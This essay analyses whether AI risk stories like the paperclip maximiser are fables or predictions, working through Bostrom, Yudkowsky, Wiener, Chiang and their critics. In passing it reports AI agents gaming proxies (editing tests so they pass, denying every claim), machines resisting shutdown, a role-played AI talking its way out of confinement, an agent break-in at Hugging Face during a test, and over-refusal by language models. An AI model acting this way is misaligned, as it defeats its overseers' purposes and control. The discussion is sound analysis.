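# Are AI risk scenarios allegories or engineering predictions? How to tell the two readings apart

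## The charge that AI risk stories are fables

People who warn about advanced AI often explain the danger with an invented story. In the best known of these, the paperclip maximiser, somebody gives a very capable AI system the job of making as many paperclips as possible. The system pursues only that goal, resists every attempt to change that goal, and eventually turns the whole earth, including its people, into paperclips and paperclip factories. The philosopher Nick Bostrom told the story in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), a short paper about superintelligence, which he defined as an intellect far better than the best human minds at almost everything, from science to social skills.

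People who tell the paperclip story usually mean it to convey something about AI systems in general. Critics reply that it is a fable, which may carry a moral but gives no guidance about what engineers will build or what will happen afterwards. Calling the story a fable can mean at least three different complaints, and a good answer to one may not address the others.

- The story is really about something else: the technology writer Nicholas Carr, whose essay Jim Nielsen quotes in *Is AI the Paperclip?* (2026), reads it as a fable about the people who are using up the world's resources to build AI.
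- The story stands in for missing evidence: Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, bring this charge against another text, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.
- Nothing could refute the story: Barnett and colleagues also hold that the book's theory only ever explains observations after the fact.

Objecting to what a story means does little to settle whether it is true. A story can stand for the AI industry and also predict, rightly or wrongly, what a certain machine would do. Complaints about the people who tell it do little to settle the question either. Mark O'Connell, who spent some months listening to them about ten years ago, recalls in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us* (2026) that he did not believe the paperclip story but found it revealing about the rationalist mindset of Silicon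 Valley. Philip Ball goes further in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, treating AI extinction as a story that the industry has imposed on everyone else. Either could be right about the tellers, and that would be a reason not to take their word for something, but it wouldn't justify rejecting an argument that anyone can check.

Missing evidence is a more serious problem, but it can be fixed, since the evidence may be in another text or turn up later. People who take AI risk seriously can make this complaint too. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, does so in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he complains that some of the least sensible voices of 2023 and 2024 used language that recalled religion or science fiction and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them.

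Critics sometimes say both that nothing could refute the story and that experience has already proved it wrong. These charges are hard to reconcile, because if nothing could refute the story, no discovery could count for or against it. When a critic makes both, it helps to ask which one they mean.

### The ideas inside the story

The paperclip story dramatises a few technical ideas, and it is easier to judge them separately from the plot.

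Misalignment is a difference between what an AI system pursues and what its makers intended. One common cause is training or judging the system on a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Nobody can turn "run the factory sensibly" into a number, so engineers count something, such as output. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) gives two examples in which an agent, an AI system that takes actions by itself, fully meets the proxy objective but defeats its purpose. One agent has to make a piece of software pass its tests, and it edits the tests. Another has to clear a backlog of insurance claims, and it denies them all.

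*The flaw in the paperclip maximizer thought experiment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the popular telling of the paperclip story misleads people, because the system may never have adopted the instructed goal. In the popular version, the whole problem is that the machine takes its instructions too literally, like a malicious genie, and a more careful instruction would have saved everyone. But developers of current systems adjust the machine over many examples until its behaviour looks right, rather than writing in a goal as a line of text, and more than one goal could produce behaviour that looks right. Better wording would do little to prevent a system from learning the wrong goal, though it would help with one that takes instructions too literally.

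The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If it is true, greater intelligence would make a paperclip-making machine better at getting paperclips but give it no reason to want something else. This is a reply to the objection that a machine so clever would surely notice how pointless paperclips are. The thesis is not an estimate of how likely anyone is to build such a machine.

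Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different final goals give reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky imagined a machine that sets out to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, and takes over the earth's resources to build more computers for the work. Its goal is very different from that of a machine that makes paperclips, but both machines can use more electricity, and neither can finish its job if somebody switches it off. The story goes further than the idea, because a step can be useful for a goal without a particular system taking it. The system may lack the ability, or its training may have made it avoid such steps.

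### One machine, seven kinds of statement

Much of the disagreement over whether AI risk stories are fables comes from people using the same story to make different claims. The table uses a single example, a paperclip machine, with invented numbers.

| Kind of statement | What it is | The paperclip machine |
|---|---|---|
| Allegory | A story whose characters and events stand for something other than themselves | The machine is the AI industry, and the paperclips are its data centres. |
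| Fable or parable | A short invented story that someone tells for its lesson, which may be true although the events never happen | A man asked a machine for as many paperclips as possible and got them, so be careful what you ask for. |
| Thought experiment | An imagined case that someone works through to find out what follows from given assumptions | Suppose that a superintelligent machine wanted only paperclips. Would it let anyone switch it off? |
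| Possibility claim | A statement that something could happen, without a probability | Somebody could build a superintelligent machine that wants only paperclips. |
| Conditional prediction | A statement of what will happen if stated conditions hold | If somebody builds that machine and nobody can stop it, it will cover the earth with paperclip factories. |
| Forecast | A statement that something will happen, with a probability or a date | There is a 2 per cent chance that such a machine will have taken over the earth's factories by 2050. |
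| Engineering prediction | A claim about how a specified kind of system will behave under specified conditions, which rests on a mechanism and which someone can check | If engineers reward a purchasing agent for every paperclip in the stock database, and let it edit that database, it will enter false deliveries in more than one test run in ten. |

Allegories and fables contain no claims about machines, so no fact about machines can refute them. A thought experiment shows only what follows from its assumptions. A possibility claim is about the world, but it is a weak claim, because refuting it requires showing that the thing described cannot exist at all.

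A forecast of disaster also requires an estimate of how likely anyone is to build the machine. For example, two people might accept the conditional prediction and both put the chance of disaster at 90 per cent if an unstoppable machine with that goal exists. One thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that anybody ever builds one, and the other thinks there is a 30 per cent chance. Multiplying gives a chance of disaster by this route of 0.9 per cent for the first person and 27 per cent for the second. Their forecasts differ by a factor of thirty although they agree about what the machine would do. Even a good argument about the machine's behaviour cannot settle a disagreement about whether it will exist, and much of the debate about the paperclip story seems to miss this.

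The last row is odd in that it asserts the least dramatic thing and takes the greatest risk. (It is also conditional in form, as most engineering predictions are. What sets it apart is that it names the system and the mechanism, and that a laboratory could run the test next week.)

A scenario's row doesn't depend on how lurid its plot is. In 1945 American physicists asked whether the first atomic bomb test might set the atmosphere on fire, a story at least as wild as the paperclips. Maciej Cegłowski, a software developer who is sceptical of AI doom, retells the episode in his talk *Superintelligence* (2016). Two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough fuse into magnesium and an alpha particle, releasing 17.7 million electronvolts, and the physicists had to find out whether that reaction could sustain itself. Their analysis convinced them that the margin of safety was satisfactory. Cegłowski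 explains that they could trust the answer because the laws of nuclear reactions were fairly simple and well understood. There are no comparable laws for predicting what a superintelligent machine would do. So people mostly stop at conditional predictions about such machines or go straight to forecasts, and the engineering predictions they can test concern much weaker systems.

### Old tales with a technical point

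An obviously fictional story can illustrate a serious technical claim, and writers on machines have used stories this way for more than sixty years. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, used two in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, 1960). In one, the sorcerer's apprentice makes a broom carry water and nearly drowns because he cannot stop it. In the other, W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes on a talisman for £200 and receives it as compensation after factory machinery kills his son at work.

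Wiener described a mechanism alongside the tales of magic. A machine may act faster than its operators can follow, so that the harm is done before they know they should switch it off. They therefore have to be sure beforehand that the purpose they gave it is the one they really have. He gave the example of a factory programmed to produce as many bottles as possible, whose owner may go bankrupt on unsaleable stock before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. This is close to the paperclip story, which came forty-three years later and ends in extinction rather than bankruptcy.

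He also made a conditional prediction that could serve as a model for others. Armies might use learning machines to decide when to launch a nuclear attack. Nobody can let a machine practise on real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country actually wants, Wiener argued, the machine will more than likely find a policy that wins on points and gives up everything else, including national survival. He states the condition, the kind of system and the reason for the failure, so a reader could dispute each one without referring to the fable.

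Wiener retold the tales in his 1964 book *God and Golem, Inc.* and developed the comparison. Magic grants exactly what you ask for, even if you should have asked for something else, and he expected learning machines to do the same. He added that people usually survive their own badly chosen aims because they compare each intermediate result with what they expected and turn back before it is too late. That safeguard disappears if designers build the whole feedback loop into a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished.

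The computer scientist Stuart Russell, and also Raghavan and Schneier, make the same point with the story of King Midas, whose touch turned his food and his daughter to gold. Raghavan and Schneier point out that the gods gave Midas exactly what he asked for, and that he could not have listed in advance every exception he would want. They then propose a measure, the "genie coefficient", of how far an agent's actions drift from what a person meant. They report no scores, so it is only a proposal for now. But it is the right kind of next step, because whether today's AI systems are literal-minded in Wiener's sense is a question of fact, which can't be settled by telling the Midas story or by pointing out that it is a myth.

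### Why the verdict goes claim by claim

Wiener's article contains folk tales, a remark about what might happen to a bottle manufacturer, and a conditional prediction about nuclear strategy, all within about a page. Bostrom's paper also presents the paperclip machine only as a possibility in one passage but makes much bolder claims about the power of a superintelligence in others. Classifying such a text as a whole as either allegory or prediction means ignoring much of it.

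Judging the whole text at once can also make one claim seem stronger or weaker because of another. A reader who finds the paperclip example ridiculous may feel that he has refuted instrumental convergence, which does not depend on paperclips. Another reader may learn that a coding agent edited its tests and feel that extinction has become more likely, although the step from one to the other is what the two sides disagree about.

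Critics can keep claims apart too. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, which he wrote in September 2026, denies that the leading AI companies have any idea how to build a superintelligence. In the same piece he treats the break-in at the AI company Hugging Face that summer, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a hacking test, as real harm and as a sign of more to come. Those are two verdicts on two claims, and a reader can accept one without the other. (When Newport says that superintelligence is many key innovations away, he is making a forecast of his own, and it needs the same scrutiny as the forecasts he rejects.)

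A reader can assess a scenario in steps, first establishing what its author claims and then separating what the story resembles from what it predicts. The next steps are to decide whether an imagined case can support a claim about physical machines, restate the story as an argument with premises and a conclusion, and identify the details whose falsity would weaken that conclusion. The reader can then ask what observation would count against the scenario, and check whether the evidence for it is an anecdote, a staged test or an incident. If the scenario gives dates, the reader can also compare its predictions with what has happened by those dates.

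## Establish what the author of the paperclip story claims

Bostrom's 2003 paper is six pages long and mentions paperclips in two sentences. Much of what people dispute about the paperclip maximiser is in neither sentence, so it helps to read both before judging.

One paperclip passage appears in a list of ways a superintelligence might differ from a human being. Bostrom writes that it "seems perfectly possible" for a superintelligence to have a single, completely arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and to resist with all its might any attempt to alter that goal. Just before this, he describes a superintelligence that wants only to serve humanity and has no wish to rebel. He uses both examples to warn readers against assuming that a very intelligent machine must want what people want. He doesn't estimate how likely either machine is.

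Bostrom returns to the paperclips three pages later, in a passage on what could go wrong. A well-meaning team of programmers might make a big mistake in designing the goal system, which "could result" in a superintelligence whose top goal is making paperclips and which turns first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom mentions two other possible failures. The builders might deliberately make the machine serve only themselves, or it might create a world that looks desirable to us now but has permanently lost something essential. He then warns readers to be careful what they wish for. That is the moral of a fable, and it is a little hard to square with his earlier suggestion that programmers don't always need to specify a goal exactly, because they could ask the superintelligence to work out what they meant.

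The machine resists a change of goal. Neither sentence describes it turning people into paperclips or anyone trying to switch it off.

Bostrom also warns near the start that, for lack of space, he can offer only "a cartoonish sketch of a few selected ideas." This warning covers the whole paper, including the parts with no story in them, so a critic can't treat it as an admission that the paperclip story is only a fable. It also doesn't show how confident he is in any one claim, which the reader has to judge from the verbs he uses.

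### The bolder claims in the same paper

Bostrom thinks the step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence may be quick, "perhaps a matter of days rather than years". He supports this only by remarking that the step looks much easier than getting to human-level AI in the first place. He also finds it plausible that the first superintelligence would be very powerful and "quite possibly" unrivalled, able to bring about almost any outcome and to kill off all other agents. He adds that it might persuade its handlers to let it out even if it were confined to an isolated computer. As experimental evidence, he cites a role-play exercise by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which one person plays the AI and tries to talk another into releasing it.

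Anyone disputing the paper would do better to start with these claims than with the paperclips, because a machine with a silly goal is merely a nuisance as long as people can stop it. The table sorts six statements from Bostrom's paper, shortened where necessary, into the kinds illustrated earlier with the paperclip machine.

| Statement | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence "vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field" | Definition | It fixes what a word means, and it would do so even if nobody ever built one. |
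| It "seems perfectly possible" for a superintelligence to have a completely arbitrary sole goal | Possibility claim | It has no probability attached, and a single workable design would make it true. |
| A design mistake "could result" in a superintelligence that wants paperclips and converts the earth | Possibility claim with a conditional prediction inside it | "Could" applies to the mistake. Once the machine exists, Bostrom treats the factories as a consequence. |
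| A superintelligence that starts with a friendly top goal will not deliberately get rid of it | Conditional prediction | He states the condition, and he limits the argument to machines with a clearly identified top goal. |
| The first superintelligence would "quite possibly" be unrivalled | Conditional prediction | It depends on somebody building one, and "quite possibly" is too vague to score. |
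| "We will probably one day have to take the gamble of superintelligence" | Forecast | It has a probability in words but no date, so it cannot fail by any particular year. |

None of these claims is an engineering prediction. Bostrom's definition leaves open whether a superintelligence would be a computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and it is hard to predict how a system will behave without specifying what kind of system it is.

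The forecast in the last row also needs more support than Bostrom gives it. He writes that people will probably develop superintelligence sooner or later *if it is feasible*, then concludes in the next sentence, without that condition, that we will probably have to take the gamble. That conclusion requires a further premise, that superintelligence is probably feasible. In his introduction he makes weaker claims. He reports that several authors see a substantial chance of superintelligence within a few decades, and he argues that nobody has good grounds for treating the chance of it within a present lifetime as negligible.

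In the paper's conclusion, Bostrom recommends building superintelligence, with great care, "as soon as possible", largely because it could protect humanity from other dangers such as nanotechnology weapons. Someone could recommend this and still think the paperclip outcome is a real danger, but it would be a strange recommendation from someone who expected that outcome.

Bostrom develops the example further in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He uses paperclips to illustrate the orthogonality thesis, alongside machines whose only goal is to count grains of sand or calculate the digits of pi. In a later chapter, on whether doom is the default outcome, he describes an AI that runs a factory and has the final goal of maximising paperclip production. He calls this type of failure "infrastructure profusion", meaning that a system turns everything within reach into equipment for its goal. He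 argues that a more modest goal, such as making exactly one million paperclips, might not help, because the machine could never be completely certain that it had counted correctly and might go on building equipment to check. His claim differs between the two texts. In 2003 he mostly pointed out that such a machine was possible, while in 2014 he argued for a conditional prediction about what a powerful machine with such a goal would do.

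### Yudkowsky's version and the squiggles

Bostrom may not have been the first to use the example. A contributor to *What's wrong with the paperclips scenario?*, a 2023 discussion on LessWrong, traced it to a message Yudkowsky sent on 11 March 2003 to the Extropians, a mailing list about future technology. Yudkowsky mentioned in passing an AI devoted to making an infinite number of paperclips. Bostrom presented his paper at a conference that summer, but he must have written it earlier, so the dates don't show who thought of the example first.

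The two men had been arguing for years about whether a superintelligence would necessarily be moral. In a December 1998 mailing-list exchange, Yudkowsky (1998) maintained that if something really was the objectively moral thing to do, superintelligent beings would reliably recognize this and do it. Bostrom answered that he was "not at all certain that being superintelligent implies being moral". Yudkowsky later came to agree with Bostrom, and the paperclip machine is a vivid illustration of that view.

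In an October 2022 Twitter exchange quoted in the LessWrong discussion, he complained that people had taken the wrong lesson from the paperclips, and called the usual lesson "false and not valuable". His complaint depends on a distinction between two ways an AI system can end up with a bad goal. *The flaw in the paperclip maximizer thought experiment* explains both as failures of communication between a person, John, and a machine, Mary. Outer misalignment happens when John fails to ask for what he meant, and inner misalignment happens when Mary misunderstands the request or doesn't care about it.

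If a factory owner asks for as many paperclips as possible and gets them, that is outer misalignment. Yudkowsky says he had inner misalignment in mind, where a system picks up the wrong goal in training. In his version, the AI ends up with a goal that it can satisfy most efficiently by making vast numbers of some tiny, worthless object. His paperclips were molecular structures that happened to be shaped like paperclips, not office supplies.

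LessWrong, which Yudkowsky founded, changed its reference entry to match in 2023. *Paperclip maximizer* (2022) had credited Bostrom with the first description. The new entry, *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, describes an AI whose goal is to fill the universe with "paperclip-shaped-molecular-squiggles". The edit history in LessWrong's *Paperclip Maximizer* shows that editors first credited Bostrom, then conversations between the two men, and then Yudkowsky alone. Some users objected to the new name because they thought a machine that makes literal paperclips and one that makes squiggles were different ideas, despite their common origin.

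One small edit is worth copying. The historical note at first stated as a fact that the original lesson was about inner misalignment. An editor changed this to say that Yudkowsky "has since stated" it. The change was right, because the passage that people quote from his 2003 message doesn't explain how the AI came by its goal. Its point is that the goal looks stupid to us only because of our own moral make-up. Bostrom's sentence about the programmers is almost as open. They make a mistake in designing the goal system, but he doesn't write that they asked for paperclips. (The terms inner and outer alignment only became common around 2019. Bostrom's factory AI of 2014, though, is a fairly clear case of a badly chosen goal.)

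### What the different lessons show

Readers have found several other lessons in the story. *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, an article on the website of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, blames "bad programming" and describes the danger as a powerful agent without common sense. The computer scientist Arun takes the warning to be that intelligence does not guarantee shared values. In *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*, an exchange on another mailing list early in 2004, one participant suggested that a paperclip machine that thought about what paperclips were for might switch to plastic, or give up fastening paper altogether. The reply was that none of this would matter to a mind that only wanted paperclips.

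A story can have many lessons without being an allegory, because real events can have many lessons too. Engineers draw different lessons from the same plane crash, but they can examine the wreckage to find out who is right about the cause. The paperclip machine is invented, so readers can check their interpretations only against the author's words, which don't establish whether the story is about inner or outer misalignment.

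Two people who both accept the paperclip story may therefore disagree about what developers should do. Someone who thinks the lesson is outer misalignment will want them to choose goals and measures more carefully. If the other person thinks it is inner misalignment, they will consider that insufficient and want a way to find out what a trained system is actually pursuing. Evidence for one mechanism does not necessarily support the other.

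Knowing who first thought of the paperclip story, or what he privately meant by it, doesn't help us judge how likely inner misalignment is. If Yudkowsky did intend a point about inner misalignment in 2003, that only affects how we should read him.

### "Nobody would build that"

Many people object that no sane company would build a paperclip maximiser. One participant in *What's wrong with the paperclips scenario?* accepts that the story would hold if such an AI existed, but is confident that one never will. He worries that people who rightly dismiss the example will also dismiss AI risk in general.

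People who use the example largely agree with the objection. According to the LessWrong entry, paperclips were chosen because anyone is very unlikely to implement such a goal and because paperclips carry no emotional charge. The objection works against a forecast about paperclips, but Bostrom made no such forecast. It doesn't weaken the claim that such a machine is possible. Whether it weakens the broader worry depends on what the paperclips represent, and there are several answers.

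One is that they stand for any goal that leaves out most of what people care about, including goals that somebody might really choose. The LessWrong entry gives the example of eliminating cancer, which a machine could do by vaporising everyone. Another example is increasing the number of smiles as a measure of happiness, which it could do by rearranging people's faces. These goals are more realistic than making paperclips, but the objector can concede that and still ask who would give a machine only one of them. Another participant in the discussion points out that the paperclip machine has no goal of avoiding harm, obeying people or shutting down when told to, so in effect somebody has designed it without an off switch. Competent engineers would presumably include one.

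People who worry about inner misalignment reply that engineers can plan for a machine to have a goal without the machine ever acquiring it. This answers the objection, but it relies on a claim about how training works that isn't in Bostrom's 2003 paper. Anyone who gives this reply has to show that training goes wrong in that way, and how often.

Others reply that people will build such things on purpose. A commenter on the Linux news site LWN, in *Human extinction from alignment problems* (2023), cites ChaosGPT, an agent that somebody built from a language model that spring and told to destroy humanity. He expects people who deliberately give AI bad goals to be a much bigger problem than accidental misalignment. ChaosGPT did little more than search the web and post on Twitter, so it is evidence of what people will ask for, but very little evidence of what a machine could do. It also differs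 from Bostrom's case, in which the programmers meant well.

An anonymous forum post, *What to think of the Paperclip Maximizer thought experiment 21 years later?*, makes a more technical version of the objection. The poster argues that a single absolute goal made sense when people expected AI to come from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a score. On this view, it doesn't match today's language models, which often cause the opposite trouble by refusing harmless requests. Yudkowsky has answered the part about a single goal by saying that the number of goals makes no difference and that one is simply easier to explain. A 2004 message to the same mailing list, *Re: One or more AIs??*, had already described a scenario in which machines divide the universe between paperclips and staples, which would be no better for us. Neither addresses the point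 about refusals. A system that turns down a request because it might hurt someone seems to have something the paperclip machine lacks. It is unclear whether that would last in a much more capable system, and Bostrom's two sentences don't address this.

### How this step goes wrong

The most common mistake is to read a possibility as a forecast. Bostrom wrote that a design error could produce a paperclip machine, and readers remember him as predicting that AI will turn the world into paperclips. Critics sometimes accuse writers of making this mistake themselves. In *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*, his response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel grants that nobody can be certain that advanced AI won't cause extinction, but he objects to "the leap from uncertainty to 'everybody dies'". Clark (2025) quotes this passage with approval in *Why Yudkowsky is probably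 wrong*. But Yudkowsky and Soares assert a conditional prediction in their title and give arguments for it, so a critic has to show that those arguments establish only a possibility.

Retellings also add details. In TDWI's *Paperclips and the End of the World* (2026), an article for people who work with data, Bostrom's machine resists being shut down and eventually uses the atoms in human bodies. Neither detail is in Bostrom's 2003 paper. The atoms appear in a list of claims that Yudkowsky put to the economist Bryan Caplan (2016), where the machine doesn't hate you but can make paperclips out of you. In CSER's version, the machine collects, buys and steals paperclips, and improves its own algorithm, before it converts the earth.

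Some of these additions are reasonable inferences. A machine that converts the whole earth would be very unlikely to spare the people on it, and one whose goal is to make paperclips has a reason to avoid being switched off. But they are still extra claims, and each one is another way for the story to be false, even though added detail tends to make it more convincing. They also gain credibility from being attributed to a paper that doesn't contain them. Because the part about atoms isn't in Bostrom's paper, critics don't refute him by refuting it, and defenders can't support it by citing him.

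The mistake that is hardest to spot is made by the author, who asserts a strong claim and then defends a weaker one when a critic attacks it. Philosophers call this a motte-and-bailey argument. The LessWrong entry leaves room for this. It introduces the squiggle machine as a thought experiment about how an AI *could* destroy humanity, with a goal that nobody is likely to implement. Later, it uses the same example to illustrate the claim that an AI not specifically programmed to be benevolent *will* be almost as dangerous as a malevolent one. If someone objects to the later claim, a defender can easily reply that the squiggles are only an illustration, which is true but doesn't support the prediction.

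It helps to ask an author for the claims without the story. Yudkowsky offered his own claims this way when he numbered his statements and asked Caplan which ones he denied. Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but found the rest of that item too full of jargon to be sure.

Authors can also narrow a claim in public, as two edits to LessWrong's entry show. The entry once stated that human values "don't" emerge spontaneously when something optimises for a goal, and this was changed to "seem unlikely to". It also stated that any future AI must have something close to human values if it is not to destroy us. An editor limited this claim to an AI with full power over everything it could ever reach, and replaced our destruction with the loss of most of what humans would consider valuable. Both new versions are less dramatic, and a critic who wants to refute them must also address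 their conditions.

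## Separate what a story resembles from what it predicts

A critic can agree about what an author claimed and still hold that the story is really about something else. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) starts from Elon Musk's example of an AI that is assigned to pick strawberries and destroys civilisation by covering the earth with strawberry fields. Chiang writes that most people find this absurd, and he thinks a surprising number of technologists take it seriously because they are familiar with this behaviour from their own companies. A startup, he argues, would love to grow exponentially and destroy its competitors until it had a monopoly. When Uber wanted more drivers with new cars, it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans, deducted the payments from their earnings, and presented this as disruption. If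 you tell people who predict AI disasters that nobody would give a machine so much freedom, they answer that an off switch wouldn't help. To Chiang, this sounds like a founder who asks only who is going to stop him. He concludes that Silicon Valley's capitalists have unconsciously created "a devil in their own image".

The novelist Charles Stross made a similar comparison the same month, telling a hackers' congress in Leipzig that corporations are very old, very slow AIs (Stross, 2017). They are artificial, the law treats them as persons, they pursue goals, and they replace their staff much as a body replaces its cells. A company may exist to brew beer or sell life insurance, but without revenue it will go bust or a bigger company will take it over. Stross therefore counts revenue as an instrumental goal, which companies share whatever their official purpose. He adds that Musk, who fears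 paperclip maximisers, runs several himself, since Tesla maximises batteries and SpaceX maximises payloads in orbit.

Chiang and Stross see the paperclip machine in companies generally, but Nicholas Carr sees it specifically in the rush to build AI. In the February 2026 essay that Nielsen quotes, he argues that Bostrom's story becomes compelling once we read it as a fable instead of a thought experiment, because people are already caught in an "AI maximizer" scenario of their own making.

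### Alexander's reply, and his readers' reply to him

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander answered Chiang in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. He agrees that companies resemble the imagined AIs, because both relentlessly pursue one goal and ignore everything else people value. But he denies that this resemblance makes fear of AI absurd. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, he argues, yet nobody concludes that stars are the real fusion plants and that engineers will never build any.

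He is also suspicious of the idea that technologists are projecting, or unconsciously attributing their own traits to something else. He complains about amateur therapists who hear a patient say that her husband hates their children, decide that she unconsciously hates them herself, and are shocked when the husband turns out to be abusing them. Anyone can invent this kind of explanation for any theory. For example, he suggests that physicists might believe in black holes because superstar physicists like Einstein take up resources that should go to the humanities.

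Several of Alexander's commenters thought he had missed the point. One, komponisto, took Chiang to be arguing that capitalism is dangerous for the reasons that billionaires think AI is dangerous, which is no argument against AI being dangerous. That reading fits most of Chiang's essay. Chiang says he is far more concerned about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon, and nearly everything he writes about them would still hold if superintelligence were a threat too.

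It doesn't fit all of it, though. Chiang writes that the doomsayers' fears are probably genuine but that this doesn't mean there is a real threat, which is sound, since sincere people can be wrong. He also writes that the fears reflect technologists' inability to see moderation as a virtue. This offers an explanation of why people believe in the threat but no reason to think they are wrong, so Alexander's complaint seems fair here.

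### Chiang's argument about the machine itself

Another commenter told Alexander that he hadn't answered Chiang's argument about AI itself. Alexander said he would if Chiang made one, and the commenter then pointed to where Chiang does. Chiang writes that superintelligence is so poorly defined that one could imagine it taking almost any form "with equal justification". His examples are a kindly genie that solves all our problems and a mathematician that only proves theorems too abstract for anyone to understand.

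He is right that the definition doesn't settle whether a superintelligence would maximize paperclips. Bostrom defines superintelligence only by what it can do, so anyone who forecasts a paperclip maximizer in particular has to give a further reason.

The argument is much weaker as reassurance. One commenter replied that if a superintelligence could take any of a billion forms, it would show a lack of imagination to suppose that most of them are safe to live with. Another pointed out that a harmless theorem-prover in one laboratory wouldn't prevent a dangerous machine somewhere else. Even the theorem-prover may not be harmless, since it resembles Minsky's machine, which took over the earth to do mathematics. These replies go too far if they are meant to show that most forms would be deadly. If we know nothing about which form a superintelligence would take, we can't assume either that most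 are dangerous or that most are safe. Both sides need to explain how a machine gets its goals.

Chiang's other objection is about insight, by which he means the ability to recognise patterns in one's own behaviour. He used to find it odd that these imaginary AIs could outthink everyone yet never ask whether their plan was a good idea. Then he realised that corporations already behave this way. The people in charge of them are presumably capable of insight, he says, but capitalism doesn't reward them for using it. If so, his example weakens his objection, because an organisation full of people who can reflect may still pursue a bad aim. Defenders of the orthogonality thesis make a fairly similar claim about machines.

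Chiang has since argued more directly against the literal prediction. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, he used his New Yorker essay to examine the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which programs design better and better versions of themselves without end, and found it less plausible the more he scrutinised its assumptions. On the Ezra Klein Show he said that most of our fears about technology are best understood as fears about how capitalism will use it. He was disputing a prediction in the essay and interpreting people's anxieties in the interview, so he could be right about either one and wrong about the other.

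### The story can fit capitalism and still be true of machines

Even if Chiang, Stross and Carr are right about companies, that doesn't tell us what a superintelligent machine with a single goal would do. Whether the paperclip story's conditional prediction is true depends on facts about such machines, not on facts about companies, such as Uber's car loans.

Carr has made a literal forecast as well. The New Atlantis quotes a blog post that he wrote when his book *The Glass Cage* was new, in which he puts "exquisitely small" odds on computers deciding to take over the world, hatching a nefarious plan and carrying it out. He thinks this is possible but not probable. Evidence could bear on that forecast whatever he now makes of the fable. (The forecast is also about a villain, whereas the paperclip machine bears nobody any ill will, so it isn't quite a forecast about Bostrom's machine.)

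The fable could still affect the forecast indirectly, by changing our estimate of how likely someone is to build a dangerous machine. If technology companies ignore side effects and resist outside control, as Chiang says, they are presumably more likely to build one, and to do it carelessly. One of Alexander's commenters made this connection, writing that the most likely builders of a runaway AI are amoral corporations that care first about money. A reader who accepts the fable therefore has some reason to worry more about the machine, not less.

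### Judging a belief by where it came from

Concluding that people are wrong because they are projecting is the genetic fallacy, which is rejecting a belief merely because of how people came to hold it. The origin of a belief does matter when we are relying on the believer's word.

An invented case shows how much it matters. A reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that some danger is real, and then hears a billionaire warn about it. Suppose that billionaires like this one would give the warning nine times in ten if the danger were real, and also nine times in ten if it weren't, because they see their own ruthlessness everywhere. The warning is then worthless as evidence, and the reader should stay at 10 per cent. But the reader has no reason to go down to 1 per cent. Even a perfect case for projection only removes the weight that the billionaire's word had added. (If the original 10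 per cent came from listening to other billionaires, it should come down too.)

Alexander points out that the theory came from Bostrom at Oxford and from Yudkowsky, who he thinks was living in Chicago at the time, and that the technology industry took an interest later. Wiener's runaway bottle factory is older still. So projection from the habits of Silicon Valley can't explain where the idea came from, although it may explain why some billionaires found it so convincing. A defender of Chiang could reply that Wiener's factory was a business too, and that the scenarios reflect capitalism in general. That may be right, but the explanation is weaker if it can be changed so easily to fit new facts.

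Sociologists have a more careful version of the argument, which concerns who benefits from the story. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues that AGI, an AI that could do any intellectual task a human can, is a "sociotechnical fiction". By this he means something imagined that people don't recognise as fiction because it comes from within science and technology. Promises of abundance and warnings of extinction are both part of this fiction, in his view, because both attract money and attention and make the people building AI look like the natural guardians of the future. One of his examples is Worldcoin, which offers identity checks and financial services for a world full of AI. Sam Altman is behind Worldcoin and also runs OpenAI, so he is selling both the technology that creates the problem and a product meant to solve it.

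This is a good reason to check what Altman says about either, but it doesn't show that he is wrong. A firm that sells smoke alarms profits from the fear of fire, even though the danger of fire is real. Companies can also gain from playing down a risk. Belsunces Gonçalves himself recalls how corporations manufactured uncertainty about tobacco and climate change to delay regulation, and in those cases the warnings were true.

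His argument also takes for granted part of what a reader might hope to learn from it. He writes that AGI functions as a sociotechnical fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible", but he reports elsewhere in the paper that researchers disagree about whether it is feasible. If it is, his account of how the idea attracts investment could still be correct, but calling the idea a fiction would be misleading. (He also complains that nobody can verify such promises in the present, which is a separate charge about testing.)

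### The charge of distraction

Many critics care less about whether the story is true than about how it affects public debate. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today, an appeal that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and discusses. Belsunces Gonçalves uses the term "wishful worries" for imagined threats that overshadow urgent problems such as algorithmic bias, environmental damage and job losses.

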